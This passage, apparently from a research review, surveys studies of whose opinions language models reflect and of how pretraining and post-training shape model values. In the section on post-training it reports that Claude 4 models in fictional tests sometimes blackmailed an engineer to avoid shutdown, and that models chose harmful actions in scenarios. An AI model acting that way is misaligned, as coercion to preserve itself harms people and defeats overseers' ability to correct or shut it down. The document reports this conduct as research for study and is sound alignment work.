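| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The post-trained model scored lower for every group, including the ones it matched best. It typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single option, and its approval of President Joe Biden was almost unanimous, unlike that of any large group of Americans. It had moved towards the most common answers among liberals and moderates and no longer reflected the disagreement within those groups.

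The differences between groups are small, and guessing evenly among the answers could explain part of the base models' higher scores. Of OpenAI's base models, ada scored higher than the far larger davinci for every political and income group. This may be because ada, the weaker model, spread its answers more evenly. If the score mainly measured knowledge of public opinion, davinci would probably have scored higher.

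Post-training did not always shift a model's opinions this way, since AI21's post-trained model still resembled the base models. Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups OpenAI's models matched resemble the workers OpenAI said it hired to rate answers, but they could not show that these workers caused the match. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought its answers somewhat closer to that group's, but the model still matched some groups better than others.

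They suggest that the base models resemble each other because all of them imitate similar pools of people who write online. A base model trained on institutional text would imitate lawyers, journalists and civil servants, most of whom have degrees. It might therefore lean towards the views of educated, well-paid people before any post-training. If so, a survey of finished assistants could find little difference between an institution-only model and a web-trained one, even though the two had reached their answers differently.

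In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) put questions to one post-trained model from Anthropic. They used their dataset GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,556 questions from two international surveys. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. When they asked the questions in Russian, the model's answers were still not closest to those of people in Russia.

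Asking the model how a Russian would answer changed its responses, but sometimes towards a stereotype. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked to answer as a Russian would. A model can associate a population with a view without having learned how much people in that population disagree about it.

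Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of training on human feedback and found no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers matched. This suggests that the national lean came from something else, perhaps the mostly English pretraining text, although even a little feedback might have been enough to produce it. A corpus of only institutional text would have a national lean too. KL3M includes American regulations and GPT-NL includes Dutch council papers, and the two countries have different ideas about what neighbours owe each other.

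### Predicting everyday norms

Newer models are very good at predicting other people's judgements. For *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating of every scenario.

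GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variation in the averages and were closer to the averages than any single participant's ratings. In a second round, Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer to the averages than 98.7% of the participants, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%.

The comparison slightly favored the models, because they had to predict the average rating while the participants gave their own. A person with unusual but sincere views therefore counted as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a norm they believe others share. That is plausible, but the participants might still have done better if they had been asked to guess the average.

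Some of the errors look like reporting bias. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.0 and reading in church at 2.7, while people rated them at 7.7 and 6.4. Hardly anyone would write down that these things are acceptable. Reporting bias does not so easily explain why the model overrated running at a football game, which it put at 7.8 and people put at 4.6. Models from different companies also tended to make the same errors, so asking several of them is a poor way to catch a mistake.

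These results show what models trained on plenty of web text can achieve. An institution-only model should be compared with a web-trained model of the same size rather than with GPT-5, because a small model would do worse than GPT-5 whatever its training text. If everyday text matters, the gap between the two same-sized models should be larger on questions about bars, dates and people's own rooms than on questions about churches, classrooms and job interviews, where written rules and official advice are more common.

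A model trained only on licensed institutional text might do better than expected, because the study's design follows one that psychologists published in 1974, and a licensed corpus can include journals that contain ratings of such scenarios. The ratings concern only injunctive norms. A model could predict perfectly how people judge an argument on a bus and still be unable to predict how often people argue on buses.

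Current models are worse at telling when people held an opinion. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to predict how people in a country had answered the same survey question in two different years. The study had 10,360 of these pairs of years, from 72 countries, and for each model it dropped the quarter of questions on which the model's knowledge seemed weakest. When opinion had changed more than slightly, both predictions were usually closer to the real answers from just one of the two years (80% to 87% of pairs, depending on the model). Each prediction was closer to the answers from its own year in only 9% to 15% of pairs. For example, Canadian attitudes to abortion shifted markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama 3.3 70B predicted similar answers for both years.

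Stating the year in the prompt did not reliably help. Developers whose licensed corpora contain a lot of public-domain text therefore cannot count on removing the influence of writing from around 1900 by telling the model to answer as people would today.

### What a survey answer measures

A model's apparent opinions can depend heavily on how researchers collect them. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) surveyed four small post-trained models with 143 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. Some prompts asked only for a number, while others asked for reasons first. The study also compared always taking the most probable next token with sampling tokens according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do.

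When Mistral 7B gave reasons, its average answers were much closer to those of Americans if it sampled its tokens than if it always took the most probable one. The mean squared difference, after rescaling every answer to run from 0 to 1, was 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 without. By the same measure, Americans and Britons differ by 0.009, and Germans and Iranians by 0.069.

A model can also match a population's average answers without matching how those answers are related. For example, people who want religion to have a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický treated each simulated conversation as one respondent and measured the correlation between the answers to each pair of questions. With the settings that gave Mistral its best averages, its pattern of correlations was 1.62 away from the American one, while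 the distances between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

Both people and models may also give the answer that sounds best. Sociologists try to reduce this *socially desirable responding* by giving respondents short descriptions of people in which several details vary at random. They ask how likely a respondent would be to show a flat to the applicant described, rather than whether the respondent dislikes foreigners, and then estimate how each detail affects the answers.

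Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, ran four such experiments on eleven models, both base and post-trained, and on about 500 people per experiment. In one, German participants were less willing to have social contact with Muslims and with people from mainly Muslim countries. Some models did the reverse and rated people from Syria above people from Poland or Ukraine. The post-trained models generally judged marginalized groups more favourably but still showed negative biases in less explicit tests. Weeber and colleagues suspect that naming a group prompts the approved answers that models learn in post-training, and warn against assuming that a method that makes people more candid will do the same for models.

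Base models should be better evidence about the training text than post-trained models, but they are harder to survey. Those in this study gave far more unusable answers, often listing several options or continuing with unrelated text. Measuring the probability a model assigns to each option, as Santurkar and colleagues did, always gives a result, but the probabilities may be nearly equal across the options.

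Institutions know that the public will read what they publish, so their text contains many socially desirable statements. A model trained only on this text might praise tolerance in every survey, even before post-training. A researcher who compared it only with web-trained base models could mistake these answers for an effect of post-training, or for evidence that the training text was free of prejudice.

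### What pretraining leaves behind

Post-training can change a model's stated opinions quickly. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through post-training. At regular points, each model wrote free-form answers to 550 questions on 11 contested subjects, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

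The largest changes generally came early in training on example answers. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and the change was nearly complete after 9% of the training. Training on another set, Alpaca, hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These effects matched the relevant examples, which were 72% neutral in WildChat and 67% supportive in Alpaca. The makers of both sets had wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration.

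Further training on pairs of better and worse answers usually changed less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal. That describes the results on abortion better than those on climate change, where one method raised support by 0.27. They attribute the generally small changes to the standard pairs, in which both answers tend to express similar values. When they made pairs whose answers took opposite sides, one common method raised support by 0.53, while another still had almost no effect.

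A developer of a licensed model could therefore accidentally bring in values from the open web. If the example answers come from a commercial chatbot, the finished assistant may copy that chatbot's neutrality on immigration, even if the developer chose the pretraining text carefully. GPT-NL's purpose-made examples reduce this risk.

Bhatia and colleagues did not vary the pretraining text and left its share of the effect to future work. In a short report on Gemini, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most of the model's safety-relevant traits come from the combination of pretraining and training on example answers, not from later stages. The team does not claim that this holds for other companies' models. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind researchers report that filtering out example answers that show an unwanted trait often fails to remove the trait, which suggests that the model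 does not learn it only from examples that openly display it.

The most direct evidence on pretraining comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which found that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training data made models choose fewer harmful actions. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens of mostly web text, of which the added documents made up about 1%. All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of answers. After this, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained without the synthetic documents chose the harmful action in 34% of the test scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained with them.

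The good examples did more than teach the base model memorized answers, since they also cut its rate of harmful choices from 40% to 6% on questions for which Tice and colleagues had written no documents. Documents about badly behaved AI systems had no effect on those questions. After post-training, the model trained on them behaved better than the ordinary one, similar to the benefit of adding 4chan posts in an earlier experiment. The researchers trained each model only once, and every question offered just two actions.

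Adding good examples only in the last 1% of the base model's training worked nearly as well after post-training as adding them throughout (15.2% harmful choices, compared with 13.2%). GPT-NL's developers reserved the last phase of pretraining for text they rated as high quality, most of it institutional. If late text influences other behaviour as strongly, this choice may have affected GPT-NL's manner more than the corpus's overall proportions suggest. A developer permitted to use only a little conversational text might then also do best to save it for the end of pretraining.

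### Does post-training set values or select them?

On one view, post-training largely sets the values users see in a model's answers, and the pretraining corpus supplies mostly language and facts. Bhatia and colleagues' results support this, as does PALMS, in which training on 80 short answers was enough to shift GPT-3's responses on sensitive subjects. If so, a model trained only on institutional text and one trained on the web should answer a values survey similarly after the same post-training, though they would still differ in what they know about daily life.

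The other view is that pretraining supplies a range of characters and viewpoints, and post-training selects among them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) argues for something close to this. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think the models' safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat, did not cover such situations, so the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, as one would expect if post-training had mainly improved one character.

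Training on about 10,000 scenarios like the tests, in which the AI always behaved well, reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets scores for its responses.

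In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a set of intended values after pretraining but before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which documents they had trained on. This suggests that the examples used in alignment training do not determine a model's values on their own.

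Even so, some of this evidence can support either view. Developers wrote the documents to produce a particular character and added them after ordinary pretraining, so this training could equally count as an early form of post-training. The documents also describe how AI systems should behave, whereas a tribunal's rulings on noise contain nothing about AI and were never meant to shape a model's character. A change of register across a whole corpus may not have effects of the same size.

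The selection view instead predicts that an institution-only model, given the same post-training as a web-trained model, will answer familiar questions similarly but differ in situations that the post-training examples did not cover. If asked directly about a noisy party, both models might suggest a friendly word with the neighbours. If a landlord asked them to handle a month of complaints, the institution-only model might return to warnings and formal notices, the most common responses in its pretraining text. It might also defend the party poorly if its corpus contained few such defences.

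The two views may each be right about different questions. Post-training conversations often cover immigration and abortion, so a model has plenty of examples to copy. Few cover how long to put up with a neighbour's drumming, so the corpus probably has more influence on the model's answer to that question. Lindsey (2026) gives another reason to expect this in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

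None of these studies gave a values survey to matched models trained on licensed and on web text. The models that Kandpal and colleagues trained on Comma and FineWeb would be a starting point, although Comma is not purely institutional and the models are small enough that many of their answers may be close to random guesses. Researchers could survey both models, give them the same post-training with example answers written by people, and survey them again. They would need to ask about both national controversies and disputes between neighbours, put each question in several formats, and compare the answers with random guessing. If post-training closed the gap between the models on immigration but not on late-night parties, that would favour the selection view and show developers which subjects their example answers had missed.
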